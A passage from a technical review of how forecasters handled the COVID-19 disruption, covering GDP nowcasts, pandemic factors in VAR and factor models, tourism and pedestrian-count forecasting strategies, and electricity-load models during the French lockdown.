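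Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have estimated in 2020, week by week, from the data available at each date. For the second quarter, the estimates of GDP growth at an annual rate were:

| Date in 2020 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 April | −2.2% |
| Mid-April, after two manufacturing surveys | −16.4% |
| Early May, after the April jobs figures | −143.1% |
| One update later | −105.4% |
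| Final estimate | −36.6% |
| First official figure, 30 July | −32.9% |

A linear model can predict that GDP will fall by more than 100%, which is impossible. Despite its new protections, the model reacted sharply to the April jobs figures, then recovered as more data arrived. Its final estimate of third-quarter GDP growth was 24.9%, compared with a first official figure of 33.1%.

The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, notes that the model's probability intervals stayed fairly narrow. This is a weakness, although the blog presents the episode as evidence of the model's flexibility. At the end of the second quarter, the 68% interval extended 1.4 points either side of the estimate, and the official figure was 3.7 points away. In the third quarter, the interval extended about 1.35 points either side, and the official figure was 8.2 points away. The official figure should fall outside a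 68% interval about a third of the time, but it should rarely be six times the interval's half-width from the estimate.

The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight. It introduces the pandemic factor on 1 April 2020, when nobody could have known that September would be a suitable month to switch it off, and it uses some techniques that econometricians developed later.

Before the pandemic, the old and new models were about equally accurate. Between 2006 and 2019, the new model's final estimates had a typical error of 1.1 percentage points against the first official figure, compared with 1.2 for the old model. The two models' errors were almost the same one and two months before publication. For the ten quarters from the end of 2020 to early 2023, the new model's typical error was 2.8 points. Almuzara and colleagues give no figure for the old model in that period, so we can't tell from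 their results whether the new features made the nowcast more accurate after the pandemic.

The estimates also became much less steady. The nowcast moved by a total of 4.8 points in an average quarter in 2017–2019, and by 26.5 points in 2021–2022. Changes to the model's parameters, including which months it classified as outliers, accounted for 19% of the movement in the later period, up from 6%. The nowcast could therefore move noticeably in a week with little economic news because the model had reclassified an old observation. The New York Fed has kept the new version running, and its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page lists an update from 28 August 2026.

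## Modelling the pandemic as a shock of its own

Downweighting treats the spring of 2020 as a series of ordinary but very large economic shocks. The New York Fed's extra factor for March to September 2020 reflects the view that the virus affected the economy in ways no earlier shock had. In 2020, spending on services fell more than spending on goods, the reverse of an ordinary recession, so even a very large ordinary shock would not reproduce what happened. If that view is right, the model needs an additional variable.

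A VAR of n series attributes their unexpected movements to n economic shocks. In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, Ng (2021) argues that the pandemic added another shock from March 2020, so a model with only n shocks wrongly attributes the effects of the virus to the economic shocks.

### Adding health data

Ng measured the monthly growth of new US cases, hospital admissions and deaths as the logarithm of each month's total divided by the previous month's. Recorded new cases rose from 16 in February 2020 to 196,830 in March, so the March value for cases is log(196,830/16), or 9.4. The measure is zero before the pandemic.

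For each economic series X, Ng then fitted a regression to the months from March to December 2020 and kept what it left unexplained:

x(t) = X(t) − [d + β₀v(t) + β₁v(t−1) + β₂v(t−2) + …]

Here v is the growth of the health measure, and x is the "de-covid" series that goes into the forecasting model. With two lags, the case data supply these values:

| 2020 | This month's growth | Last month's | Two months ago |
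|---|---|---|---|
| March | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| April | 1.5 | 9.4 | 0 |
| May | −0.2 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| June | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| July | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The value 9.4 dominates a different column in each of the first three months, so the three coefficients work almost like Cascaldi-Garcia's separate dummies for March, April and May. The methods differ from June because a dummy can absorb a whole month, while the health term removes only as much as its coefficients imply, and the spring data largely determine those coefficients.

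The crucial March value is also somewhat arbitrary. The data show no hospital admissions in February 2020, and a growth rate can't be calculated from zero, so Ng assumed there was one. That gives a March value of 8.8, while assuming ten would have given 6.5.

The same correction works in a VAR. Ng added v and its lags to every equation, which removes the influence of the virus from both the outcome and the past values on the right-hand side. Ng tested this on a VAR of unemployment and industrial production. When the model is estimated on data from 1961 to 2019, the effects of a surprise rise in unemployment build up for eight months and then fade slowly. Adding the 2020 data made the estimated effects generally larger and removed the gradual build-up. Including the health data restored their original size and shape.

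Without health data, the VAR's estimated shocks for April 2020 are 9.6 for unemployment and −11.8 for production. Adding case data reduces them to 0.25 and −0.25 on the same scale, because the model then attributes almost all of that month's apparent economic shock to the virus. A COVID shock has much larger estimated effects than an ordinary shock, but they don't last as long. Unemployment returns to its starting point after about a year, and the effect on production is statistically significant for only two months.

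This version assumes that the virus affects the economy but not the reverse. Ng relaxed the assumption by making the health measure a third series in the VAR, with its own equation. The responses to an unemployment shock were similar.

Recovering the pre-2020 results is only limited evidence that the economy had not changed. Once the health term accounts for the spring of 2020, nearly all the remaining information comes from before 2020, so the old estimates would probably return even if the economy had changed. Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that Ng also gave the data separate averages before and after March 2020. An earlier version used a dummy variable for March itself as well. The stable results therefore describe movements around two averages and leave out the initial collapse.

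Including health data in a model can considerably change how the period is interpreted. Ng used such data to allow for the virus and found that the economy was about as unpredictable in 2020 as in the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. Ho contrasts this with a model by Carriero and colleagues that had no health data, in which uncertainty peaked at about three times its 2007–09 level.

Researchers haven't settled how much of the shock was economic. The June 2026 version of *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* cites Ng on this point, but its vector autoregression (VAR) uses no health data. Instead, the model scales the errors separately for each month from March 2020 to October 2023.

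### One extra factor for 128 series

Stock and Watson added a pandemic term without using any health data. Their dynamic factor model is

Y(t) = ΛF(t) + ΓC(t) + u(t)

Y(t) holds the month's values of all the economic series. F(t) holds the three ordinary factors that the series have in common, and Λ records how strongly each series responds to each of them. C(t) is a single COVID factor, Γ records the responses to it, and u(t) is the part of each series that no factor explains. They estimated the model in three steps:

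1. They estimated F and Λ on data from January 1970 to February 2020, when C is zero by assumption. They used 77 of the 128 series, leaving out totals that merely add up other series.
2. They kept Λ fixed and found the values of F that best fitted the series in each month from March 2020.
3. They took what the ordinary factors had left unexplained and extracted the one factor that accounted for most of it. This gave C and Γ.

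On its own, the pre-2020 model got the direction of change wrong for many series. Adding a separate pandemic factor, C, raised the explained share of the variation across series by more than 60 percentage points between March and July 2020. From 2022 it added less than 10 points, and in 2023 almost nothing. In earlier work, Stock and Watson had found that unusually large shocks to the existing factors were enough to explain the 2007–09 recession.

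Stock and Watson set the COVID factor C to 1 in April 2020, so each number in Γ is the factor's effect on a series' growth that month, beyond what the ordinary factors implied, in pre-pandemic standard deviations. The effect was −60 for health care, −40 for restaurants and hotels, +13 for furniture and household equipment, and +16 for recreational goods. The COVID factor thus mainly measures the switch from services to goods. Stock and Watson found that the growth of goods consumption minus 13.5 times the growth of services consumption tracks the factor closely, so other forecasters can approximate it from published data.

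The COVID shock, as distinct from the COVID factor, is each month's unexpected news about the virus and how people respond to it. It moves the COVID factor, but also the ordinary factors, for instance when frightened households cut their spending in general. The ordinary factors describe the path of total employment well, and the COVID factor adds very little, but the COVID shock explains nearly all of that path because it moved the ordinary factors.

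To separate the COVID shock from ordinary ones, Stock and Watson assume that an ordinary economic shock cannot affect the COVID factor within the same month. Someone might spend a stimulus payment at a restaurant and catch the virus there, but symptoms took about five days to appear, and death came on average 30 days after admission to hospital. Reporting could add another week. If people reacted mainly to reported deaths, spending took four to eight weeks to affect their fear of the virus. But the model lets the COVID shock affect the economy immediately, because in March 2020 the virus led to shutdowns, layoffs and a relief law within weeks.

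They predicted C from the previous month's values of C and F, and treated the prediction error as the COVID shock. They estimated this relation on data from July 2020 to February 2023 so that the extreme values of March and April 2020 would not distort it, then applied it to the spring of 2020 as well. The table shows the share of each series' variation between March 2020 and December 2021 that the COVID shock explains.

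| Series | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Employment growth | 97% |
| Unemployment rate | 95% |
| Total consumption | 75% |
| Consumption of services | 73% |
| Housing starts | 56% |
| Consumption of durable goods | 37% |

One shock can account for almost the whole path of the labour market, including its very fast recovery. It explains spending on durable goods less well, which rose again with the stimulus payments of early 2021. The model also misses the stocking-up of March 2020 and the rebound in air travel in 2021. Stock and Watson suggest that it misses the rebound because people book flights long after they decide to travel, and the model allows for delays of only four months.

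### The link to deaths, and how it faded

The COVID shock is estimated entirely from economic data, yet it closely follows the waves of COVID deaths. Its largest value is in March 2020 and its second largest is in December 2020, when deaths were rising towards their winter peak. This is good evidence that the shock measures the pandemic, rather than just whatever the old model could not explain.

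The economic response to each death became much smaller over time. Stock and Watson regressed the shock on deaths in four successive periods of eight months:

| Period | Coefficient on deaths |
|---|---|
| March–October 2020 | 0.083 |
| November 2020–June 2021 | 0.027 |
| July 2021–February 2022 | 0.025 |
| March–October 2022 | 0.013 |

Each regression has only eight observations and no reported standard errors, so the exact values mean little. The decline is plausible, however, because people learned to protect themselves, grew tired of restrictions, and could get vaccinated from the end of 2020. Two earlier studies, one co-written by Stock, also found a falling response, though a less steep one.

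Stock and Watson conclude that the COVID shock masked ordinary business-cycle behaviour but did not end it. By 2023 the expansion looked largely normal. They tested whether each of the 128 series responded to the ordinary factors from March 2023 to September 2024 as it had before the pandemic. Five series failed at the 5% significance level and eleven at the 10% level, slightly fewer than the six and thirteen that chance alone would produce. The factors also affected one another much as before, except that shocks to the consumption factor faded faster. Their estimate of trend GDP growth was nearly the same in 2024 as at the end of 2019.

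Stock and Watson acknowledge that nineteen months are too few to detect moderate changes. The test also covers only the period after the pandemic. The model assumes that Λ stayed the same during the pandemic, so any temporary change in how series responded to the ordinary factors would have ended up in C or in the unexplained part.

### Where the pandemic ends and ordinary shocks begin

In a comment published with Stock and Watson's paper, Mark Gertler accepted their account of output and jobs. Restaurant bookings, which fell almost to zero in spring 2020 and were back to normal by mid-2021, supported their dating of the COVID shock. His reservation was about inflation, which their data leave out and which took off in late spring 2021, when the shock was already fading. Few economists doubt that the pandemic set off the inflation, but the model attributes the stimulus payments behind part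 of the rise to an ordinary factor, and Gertler thought the COVID factor probably did not explain the supply-chain problems either.

Lucrezia Reichlin, the second discussant, compared the COVID factor to a dummy variable that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. She supported this with a GDP nowcasting model that had kept its pre-pandemic coefficients. Its errors jumped in 2020, fell rapidly by the end of 2021, and had returned to their earlier size by the end of 2023.

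Reichlin was less convinced by how Stock and Watson treat the stimulus payments of January and March 2021. They count the payments as ordinary shocks and estimate that these brought unemployment down to 5% about two months sooner. She objected that the payments were exceptional in size and effect, since households appeared to save the money when it arrived. The estimate also assumes that nothing else important happened in those months. Prices fit the idea of a short disturbance less well than output does. In her data, price changes still varied unusually widely between industries after output growth had become more even again.

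At the same conference, David Romer questioned this division because Congress would almost certainly not have passed any of the relief packages without the pandemic, yet the model treats the later ones as separate shocks that happened to offset the damage. Stock replied that the early events, including the first package, were best seen as one big shock, but that the later ones were not. Watson conceded that the pandemic caused some of the early shocks to the ordinary factors, and that the model missed this link because of its limited lags.

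The percentages in the table above depend on this choice. If the 2021 payments counted as consequences of the pandemic, the COVID shock would explain more of the variation in durable goods and would last longer. If Reichlin is right that a similar payment in an ordinary year would not have the same effect, early 2021 is a poor guide for forecasting the effects of ordinary fiscal policy, even though the COVID factor was small by then.

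### Restrictions and the natural rate of interest

The New York Fed defines the natural rate of interest as the real short-term rate expected when an economy is at full strength and inflation is stable. Nobody can observe this rate, so the bank publishes estimates from two related models that infer it from GDP, inflation and interest rates. Broadly, if output stays below the economy's potential at a given interest rate, the models estimate that the natural rate is lower. Restaurant closures during the pandemic reduced output, and could therefore have made these estimates misleadingly low.

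In *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (2023), Holston, Laubach and Williams changed their model in two ways. They let the size of the shocks vary, which reduces the influence of extreme quarters, and they added a lasting supply shock that directly lowers potential output. According to a speech on the New York Fed's website, the supply shock follows the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Stringency Index, which combines measures of each government's containment and shutdown policies.

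Suppose each index point lowers potential output by 0.1% and the index is at 70. Potential output is then 7% lower. If output is 9% below its old path, the model has to attribute only the remaining 2 percentage points to weak demand or an extreme error.

Holston and colleagues reported that their two changes, an extra term and volatility scaling, left the estimates for the years before the pandemic similar to those of the original models. For the end of 2022, *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* put the natural rate in the United States, Canada and the euro area close to its level just before the pandemic, and found no evidence that the era of low natural rates had ended. Its estimates of potential output, however, were below pre-pandemic projections. In a later version, Holston and colleagues called both changes necessary, the scaling because the shocks were extremely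 large and the extra term because they were unusual in nature.

The index measures government rules, but much of the fall in activity came from people's own caution, which could begin before a rule and outlast it. Its producers also stopped updating it, so the supply shock in 2023 and 2024 follows the researchers' assumption of a smooth decline to zero instead of new observations.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2020

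All these models are retrospective. Using a pandemic term to forecast during the event is harder, because the forecaster needs to know both how the virus affects the economy and how the virus itself will develop. In a survey, Ho considers how much of this forecasters could have known at the time. They had to decide whether the economy was facing unusually large shocks, a new kind of shock, or ordinary shocks whose effects would spread and fade differently. The early months showed signs of all three. Social distancing made changes larger and more sudden, health had become an economic influence, and many layoffs were temporary, which suggested that unemployment would fall faster than usual.

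In April 2020, Primiceri and Tambalotti modelled the pandemic as a new shock. They attributed all the unexpected economic movements of March and April to it and assumed a path for it after that. In the scenario that Ho examines, the shock was close to zero from about January 2021, which proved too optimistic about the virus. The economic forecast was still too pessimistic. It was based on the assumption that the shock's effects would fade as slowly as those of an ordinary shock, but unemployment and consumption recovered so fast that they moved outside even the 95% prediction intervals.

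Ho recommends starting from the old rate of fading, giving some probability to a faster one, and updating that probability as new data arrive. This would have widened the intervals and moved them in the right direction.

The same reasoning applies to the relationships between series. At the end of June 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model estimated that second-quarter GDP had been 12% below its level at the end of 2019 and investment 22% below. GDP was actually 10% below and investment 9% below. Ho argues that a forecaster could have anticipated that the model would overstate the fall in investment, because firms have less reason to cancel investment if they expect a downturn to be short.

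Correcting forecasts with errors from an earlier crisis also worked badly. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović adjusted their April 2020 forecasts using the errors their models had made in the 2007–09 recession. They predicted that GDP would shrink at annual rates of about 10% in the second quarter and 5% in the third. It shrank at an annual rate of 33% in the second quarter and grew at 38% in the third.

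Writing in June 2021, when the outcomes of 2020 were known, Ho maintains that forecasters in March 2020 already considered a deeper but shorter recession possible, even likely. They may have, but Ho also notes that the consensus forecasts in Lenza and Primiceri's exercise overpredicted unemployment. Forecasters can expect a faster recovery than usual and still misjudge how much faster it will be.

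### A moving relation and a term with one use

Early in the pandemic, two or three months of observations were too few to estimate reliably how strongly the economy reacted to cases or deaths. By the time there were enough data to try, the reaction had changed.

In the data that Ng used, the United States recorded 55,315 COVID deaths in April 2020 and 95,387 in January 2021. Stock and Watson's estimates put the economic effect per death that winter at about a third of its spring level. A forecaster in October 2020 who had measured the spring effect perfectly and predicted the January deaths exactly would therefore have overestimated the economic damage roughly threefold.

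Cases were even harder to compare over time. Recorded cases in December 2020 were seven times those of April, partly because tests had been scarce in the spring. Ng uses growth instead of levels, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cases more than doubled in November 2020, giving a growth value of 0.86, over half of April's 1.49. Yet unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April, while in the autumn and winter its decline only slowed.

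A model could let the coefficient on deaths decline over time, but in 2020 forecasters would also have had to guess how fast. The declining effect matters less for estimating a model afterwards, because most of the distortion comes from a few months in spring 2020, and a health term that fits those months removes it even if it fits the later waves badly. But dummies or scaled errors achieve much the same result with fewer assumptions about the virus. Modelling the pandemic as a separate shock is more useful for explaining why services collapsed while goods boomed, or for working out what another wave might do.

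The COVID factor offers no direct help with a different kind of shock. It is zero in every month before March 2020 and almost zero from 2023, and its pattern of closed restaurants and booming furniture sales would be wrong for a banking crisis or an energy shortage. But Stock and Watson's second step could be useful again. If the ordinary factors leave large errors in many series in the same month, and the errors share a pattern, the economy is probably facing something the old model cannot describe. A forecaster could run this check as soon as the first month's figures arrived, but it would not show how long the disturbance would last.

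## Six ways to forecast an interrupted series, tested on tourism and pedestrian counts

A tourism board or city council often has only one series to forecast and ordinary software, so it cannot extract a COVID factor from 128 related series. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar wrote for forecasters in that position. They describe six strategies for forecasting an interrupted series, nearly all of which they had used in their consulting work, and test five of them on monthly arrivals to Australia and daily pedestrian counts in Melbourne.

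### What each strategy forecasts

Suppose a monthly series averages 100 for five years, with no trend or seasonal pattern, then falls to 60 for three months. The table gives forecasts for the fourth month. Except in the two adaptive rows, the underlying model forecasts the series' average.

| Strategy | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adaptive model, fast (α = 0.8) | 60.3 |
| Adaptive model, slow (α = 0.1) | 89.2 |
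| Intervention model, if the disruption continues | 60 |
| Intervention model, if the disruption ends | 100 |
| Disrupted months set to missing | 100 |
| Disrupted months replaced with estimates | 100 |
| Disrupted months given a tenth of the usual weight | 99.8 |
| Average of 60.3, 60, 100 and 100 | 80.1 |

An adaptive model needs no information about the event. The usual choice is exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it by a fraction α of each new error:

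new level = old level + α × (latest value − old level)

With α = 0.8, the estimate falls from 100 to 68, then 61.6, then 60.3. But the forecasts also react more to noise in ordinary months, when a random blip of 5 points moves the next forecast by 4. A high α also widens the prediction intervals. If one-month errors have a standard deviation of σ, the error variance h months ahead is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²), so the 95% interval twelve months ahead is about ±2.1σ when α is 0.1 and ±5.7σ when it is 0.8. A model that discounts old data this heavily also loses the old seasonal pattern, so the strategy suits cases where nobody expects that pattern to return.

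An intervention model adds variables that describe the event, such as a dummy that equals 1 throughout a lockdown. The analyst can also set this dummy to 1 for future months, unlike Cascaldi-Garcia's time dummies, which each covered one past month and had no use afterwards. In the example, the lockdown's estimated effect is −40, so the forecast is 60 if the analyst assumes the lockdown will continue next month and 100 if not. The model retains past seasonal patterns. It also assumes that the series will behave as it used to once the dummy returns to 0, so its forecast intervals are too narrow if the event has lasting effects.

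Treating the disrupted months as missing produces a counterfactual forecast, an estimate of what the series would have been without the event. Forecast intervals widen across the gap because the model has no recent value to start from. In the autoregression with φ = 0.8, a long gap widens the next month's interval from ±2 to its limit of about ±3.3.

Replacing the disrupted months with estimates gives nearly the same forecasts and works with software that cannot handle gaps. Retailers do this for stock-outs, when sales fall to zero even though customers still want the product. But the model treats the estimates as real observations, so the interval in the autoregression example shrinks back to ±2 without any new information.

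Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar think downweighting is a good compromise between an adaptive model and an intervention model, and expect it to be useful in many situations. But they had never used it in practice and did not test it, because most forecasting software does not accept weights. The best evidence on downweighting therefore comes from VARs such as Lenza and Primiceri's.

Averaging several methods often improves forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. But some of the methods here are meant to forecast the disruption, and others what would happen without it. The average of 80 would be wrong whether the disruption continued or ended.

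### Arrivals to Australia

Australia closed its borders in March 2020. Short-term visitor arrivals fell to 2,250 in April, stayed near zero until late 2021, and then rose as the country reopened. The official reopening was on 21 February 2022. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar used data from January 2000 to May 2023 and made twelve-month forecasts, with 90% intervals, from the end of 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

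They fitted the models to the logarithm of arrivals. This keeps the forecasts above zero and makes a rise from 2,000 to 4,000 visitors count the same as one from 400,000 to 800,000. Without the logarithm, the forecasts would allow for swings as large in a month with a few thousand visitors as in an ordinary month.

The forecasts for 2020 used only data from before the pandemic, so they continued the old pattern. By the end of 2020, the data included several months of very low arrivals, and exponential smoothing and an ARIMA model forecast more of the same, which was about right for most of 2021. By the end of 2021, arrivals had just begun to rise, but this barely affected either model's forecast. Both forecast a fairly flat 2022, though with wide intervals. The forecasts made at the end of 2022 followed the upward trend, and the one from exponential smoothing was much closer to the actual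 figures. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar concluded that neither model works particularly well for a disruption this large.

The intervention model included a level shift from March 2020 to October 2022 and a ramp variable that rose by one each month from October 2021 to October 2022. The level shift gave relatively good forecasts for 2021. The forecasts for 2022 were very poor because the model had to estimate the ramp's slope from only three observations, October to December 2021, and greatly overestimated it.

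A slope on a logarithmic scale is a constant rate of growth, so an error in it compounds. If arrivals had doubled in each of those three months, extending the ramp by ten more months would put the forecast for October 2022 at 1,024 times the December figure. The first months of a reopening are a poor sample for estimating long-run growth because arrivals start from almost nothing.

The intervention dates also rely on hindsight. A forecaster at the end of 2020 could not have known to end the level shift in October 2022 or to start a ramp in October 2021. The good forecasts for 2021 required only the assumption that the border would stay closed for most of the year, but the later ones also depended on the end date.

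When Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar set the 32 months from March 2020 to October 2022 to missing, the forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were all for a world without the pandemic. The forecasts for 2023 could use two new observations, from November and December 2022. These lowered the forecasts and made them much better, but the intervals were too narrow, even though Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar generally expect intervals to stay wide after a gap until the model has enough new data. A likely reason is that the model's estimate of its typical error was still based on two decades of ordinary months, and two observations could hardly change it.

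For the version with estimates, they replaced each disrupted month's value with the average for the same month in the three years before March 2020. The forecasts were similar, and the intervals were even narrower.

The average of all these methods did reasonably well for 2023 but particularly badly for 2021 and 2022. It combined forecasts of tourism under closed borders with forecasts of normal tourism, and for 2022 it also included the forecast that climbed out of control.

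### Counterfactuals and expert scenarios

Arrivals in 2021 and 2022 depended mostly on when the government would reopen the border, which past tourism data could not predict. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild (2021) therefore combined statistical models with expert judgement. They fitted the models to historical data to forecast international arrivals and domestic travel as if the pandemic had never happened. They then used a survey of 443 tourism experts to obtain recovery paths, from pessimistic to optimistic, each with probabilities attached.

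The 2023 journal version averaged the forecasts of several models and then reconciled them, which means adjusting them so that the parts sum to the total. If separate models predict 60 holidaymakers, 30 business travellers and 100 visitors in total, at least one of those forecasts has to change.

The counterfactual forecast estimates how many visitors would have come without the pandemic, while the experts' paths estimate how many will actually come. If the counterfactual for some month is 800,000 visitors and the experts' middle path is 320,000, the industry should plan for 320,000 and can expect a loss of 60%. Comparing the experts' figure with 2019 instead would leave out the growth that would have happened without the pandemic.

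The border stayed closed throughout 2021, so any path with a strong recovery in international arrivals that year was too optimistic. Tourism Research Australia's *Tourism forecasts Australia 2022–2027* (2022) describes a steady increase in international visitors after the reopening early in 2022. Exponential smoothing, which used no information about the border, forecast most of 2021 well by extending the recent past, but it then missed the recovery. Experts could include a reopening in their scenarios, though they had to guess its date. Nobody can check the counterfactual for those years.

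Governments used the same approach. Late each year, Tourism Research Australia normally produces forecasts from fairly predictable information, such as airline capacity, the price of travel, travellers' incomes and the season. During the pandemic it published scenarios instead, in *Tourism recovery scenarios* (2021). It has since gone back to forecasts but still uses judgement. *Tourism forecasts for Australia 2025 to 2030* drew on survey responses and feedback from a panel of experts in universities, industry and government.

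Experts can also adjust a model's forecasts directly. *Forecasting tourism recovery amid COVID-19* did this for Hong Kong with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's views. The baseline came from an error-correction model. Hendry had warned that such models keep predicting a return to the old level after a lasting shift. The experts' adjustments tied the return to a recovery scenario, so the forecasts could be only as accurate as that scenario.

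### Footfall in Melbourne through six lockdowns

Melbourne had six lockdowns, lasting between 5 and 111 days, so a model could use data from one to forecast the next. The city counts pedestrians with automatic sensors. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar averaged the daily totals for 2019–2021 from the 25 sensors, out of 66, that had no more than 30 days of missing data. They fitted each model to the 2019 data and forecast the next seven days. They then added a week of data, refitted the model and forecast again, repeating this to the end of 2021.

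An ARIMA model with no information about lockdowns mostly adapted to them, forecasting badly for the first few weeks of the first lockdown but only for the first day or two of the later ones. Adaptive models had struggled with Australian arrivals, where they had to forecast a year ahead and received new data only once a year. In Melbourne, a missed change affected the forecasts for only a few days before the next refit.

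Adding a dummy variable for lockdown days improved the forecasts a little, except around the first lockdown. Before that lockdown, the dummy was 0 on every day in the training sample, so the model could estimate its effect only from the second lockdown on. The forecaster must also know which of the next seven days will be under lockdown. That is easy in the middle of a 111-day lockdown but much harder just before a 5-day one.

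The first lockdown officially ran from 31 March to 12 May 2020, but most people had chosen to stay and work at home for more than a week before it began. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar therefore moved the start to 23 March. Forecasts for the periods on either side of the lockdown were still poor, because many people had already begun to stay away from the city and were reluctant to return when the lockdown ended.

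Setting lockdown days to missing gave forecasts of what footfall might have been without that particular lockdown. Replacing those days with estimates worked less well. The estimates used data from before and after each lockdown, so the "forecasts" for lockdown days ran smoothly between the two periods, and nobody could have made them at the time. They matched neither the empty streets nor a plausible ordinary week.

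This time the average included only the ARIMA and intervention models, which were both meant to forecast actual footfall, and it did relatively well except around the first lockdown.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar judged both tests from charts and published no table of errors. They argue that choosing a strategy is partly subjective and that comparing accuracy alone cannot settle it. This is clearly right during a disruption, when it makes no sense to mark down a forecast of a pandemic-free April 2020 because only 2,250 visitors came. But after the disruption, all the strategies are meant to predict the same numbers, so error measures would be informative. The comparison for Australian arrivals would have covered only a short period, since the data end five months into 2023. For Melbourne, they could have scored forecasts for the weeks between lockdowns.

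They advise using an intervention model if a few simple variables can describe the event, and an adaptive model if the event is complicated, its timing is unknown or the series is unlikely to return to its old behaviour. Treating the disrupted observations as missing suits a forecaster who doesn't need forecasts for the disruption itself. This guidance is reasonable and comes from experienced forecasters, but two series and a set of charts are not enough to show how often it would lead to the best choice.

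### How the ranking of methods changed in Portugal

The Australian tests lack a scored comparison of methods, but Mueller and Sobreira (2024) provide one for Portuguese tourism in *Tourism forecasts after COVID-19*, which ran a forecasting competition between time-series methods on regional data. The stable seasonal patterns of earlier years did not persist in 2020, and every method had a significant forecast breakdown, even though the change was temporary. Some methods broke down much more severely than others, so their ranking changed, especially in the regions that the pandemic hit hardest.

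Tourism declined much less in regions with a larger share of domestic tourists, and its seasonal pattern shifted less. Residents could still holiday within the country, and by the second summer many did. According to CaixaBank Research's *'Annus horribilis' for Portuguese tourism*, residents' overnight stays in August 2021 were 62% above August 2019 levels in Madeira and 40% above in the Azores. A national total combines residents with foreign visitors, whose numbers changed very differently, so a forecaster with separate series for the two groups had an advantage.

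Müller's related master's thesis, *Measuring the Impact of Data Anomalies on Tourism Demand Forecasts*, compared methods on three regional series of monthly overnight stays from 2000 to 2022. ARIMA and exponential smoothing were the most accurate before the pandemic but lost much of their accuracy afterwards. The naïve method, which repeats the latest relevant value, did comparatively well in the months after the outbreak. On seasonally adjusted data, the drift method, which adds the average past change to the latest value, competed with the best models and lost less accuracy than they did when the pandemic arrived.

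These results are consistent with those from the invented level-shift series, on which repeating the last value beat the autoregression. They are weaker evidence that simple methods are better in general, because a few very bad months can decide a ranking. Suppose method A has an average error of 2 in 30 ordinary months and 60 in 6 disrupted ones, while method B has average errors of 4 and 40. Over all 36 months, A's average error is 11.7 and B's is 10, so B ranks higher even though its average error was twice A's in the 30 ordinary months.

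Mueller and Sobreira found that simple adjustments to the data can reduce this effect when analysts assess forecasts after the event. But an adjustment that restores a sensible ranking in 2023 would not have helped a hotel in Madeira predict how many guests it would have in the summer of 2020.

### The same shift at different distances

Sprangers and colleagues used their generator of artificial series to test how much the timing of a shift matters. They created monthly series of 144 observations in two versions, identical except that one contained a single lasting level shift of three standard deviations. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

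- Seasonal naïve repeats the value from the same month of the previous year.
- AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing automatically and fits it to the whole history.
- NHITS is a neural network that bases each forecast on the latest 18 months.

The table shows how much the shift added to each method's error, averaged over five sets of 300 series. The unit is the seasonal naïve method's average error within the training data.

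| Position of the shift | Seasonal naïve | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without a shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 0 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after the forecast began | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

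The seasonal naïve figures depend almost entirely on how many forecasts repeat months from before the shift. If the shift came six months before the forecast, half of the last twelve months are at the old level, and repeating those twelve months over an 18-month horizon puts 12 of the 18 forecasts at the old level. If the shift came one month before, 17 of the 18 are at the old level. The ratio of 17 to 12 is 1.42, which matches the ratio of the two figures, 1.62 and 1.14. A shift more than a year before the forecast does no harm, because the last twelve months are all at the new level.

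AutoETS had nearly as much trouble as the others one month after the shift, when a single value at the new level could still have been an outlier. Five months later it had absorbed most of the change, and the added error was about a tenth as large. But even a shift six years in the past still raised its error by roughly 9%, because the model fits its whole history, including the jump. NHITS had the opposite profile. It almost ignored shifts outside its 18-month window and coped worst with recent ones. (Its figure for a shift exactly 18 months back is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.)

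Sprangers and colleagues work at Nixtla, the company that develops the generator, and they describe the results as expected. The experiment is also simpler than the pandemic, since each series shifts once and never shifts back. If a series fell and later recovered, each method would go through the difficult months after a shift twice. A business that refitted AutoETS six months after its sales collapsed might have had good forecasts again, until a reopening raised sales and the forecasts became too low.

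## Models that keep learning: electricity demand during lockdown

A power grid can store only a small fraction of the electricity its customers use, so supply has to match demand almost from moment to moment. Grid operators and suppliers forecast the next day's demand (the load) hour by hour, and see the actual figures within a day. A load model can therefore correct itself every day, whereas the models in the Australian tourism test received new data once a year.

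### When every day looks like a Saturday

EDF, the main French electricity supplier, relies on a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up separate effects and allows some of them to be curves. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used a version that looks roughly like this:

load = day of the week + yesterday's load + last week's load + time of year + temperature + trend + error

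They fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from January 2012 to August 2019.

After non-essential businesses closed in March 2020, the daily load profile in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's every day of the week. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares demand in Boston on two weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two clear peaks on 20 March 2019, but on 20 March 2020 it was fairly flat, with a small peak in the early evening.

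The French model had no input for any of this. The previous day's load lowered the forecast somewhat, but the weekday effect still added demand as if offices and shops were open. The forecasts were too high day after day, and the average error rose from its usual 1% or so to around 5% in the first weeks.

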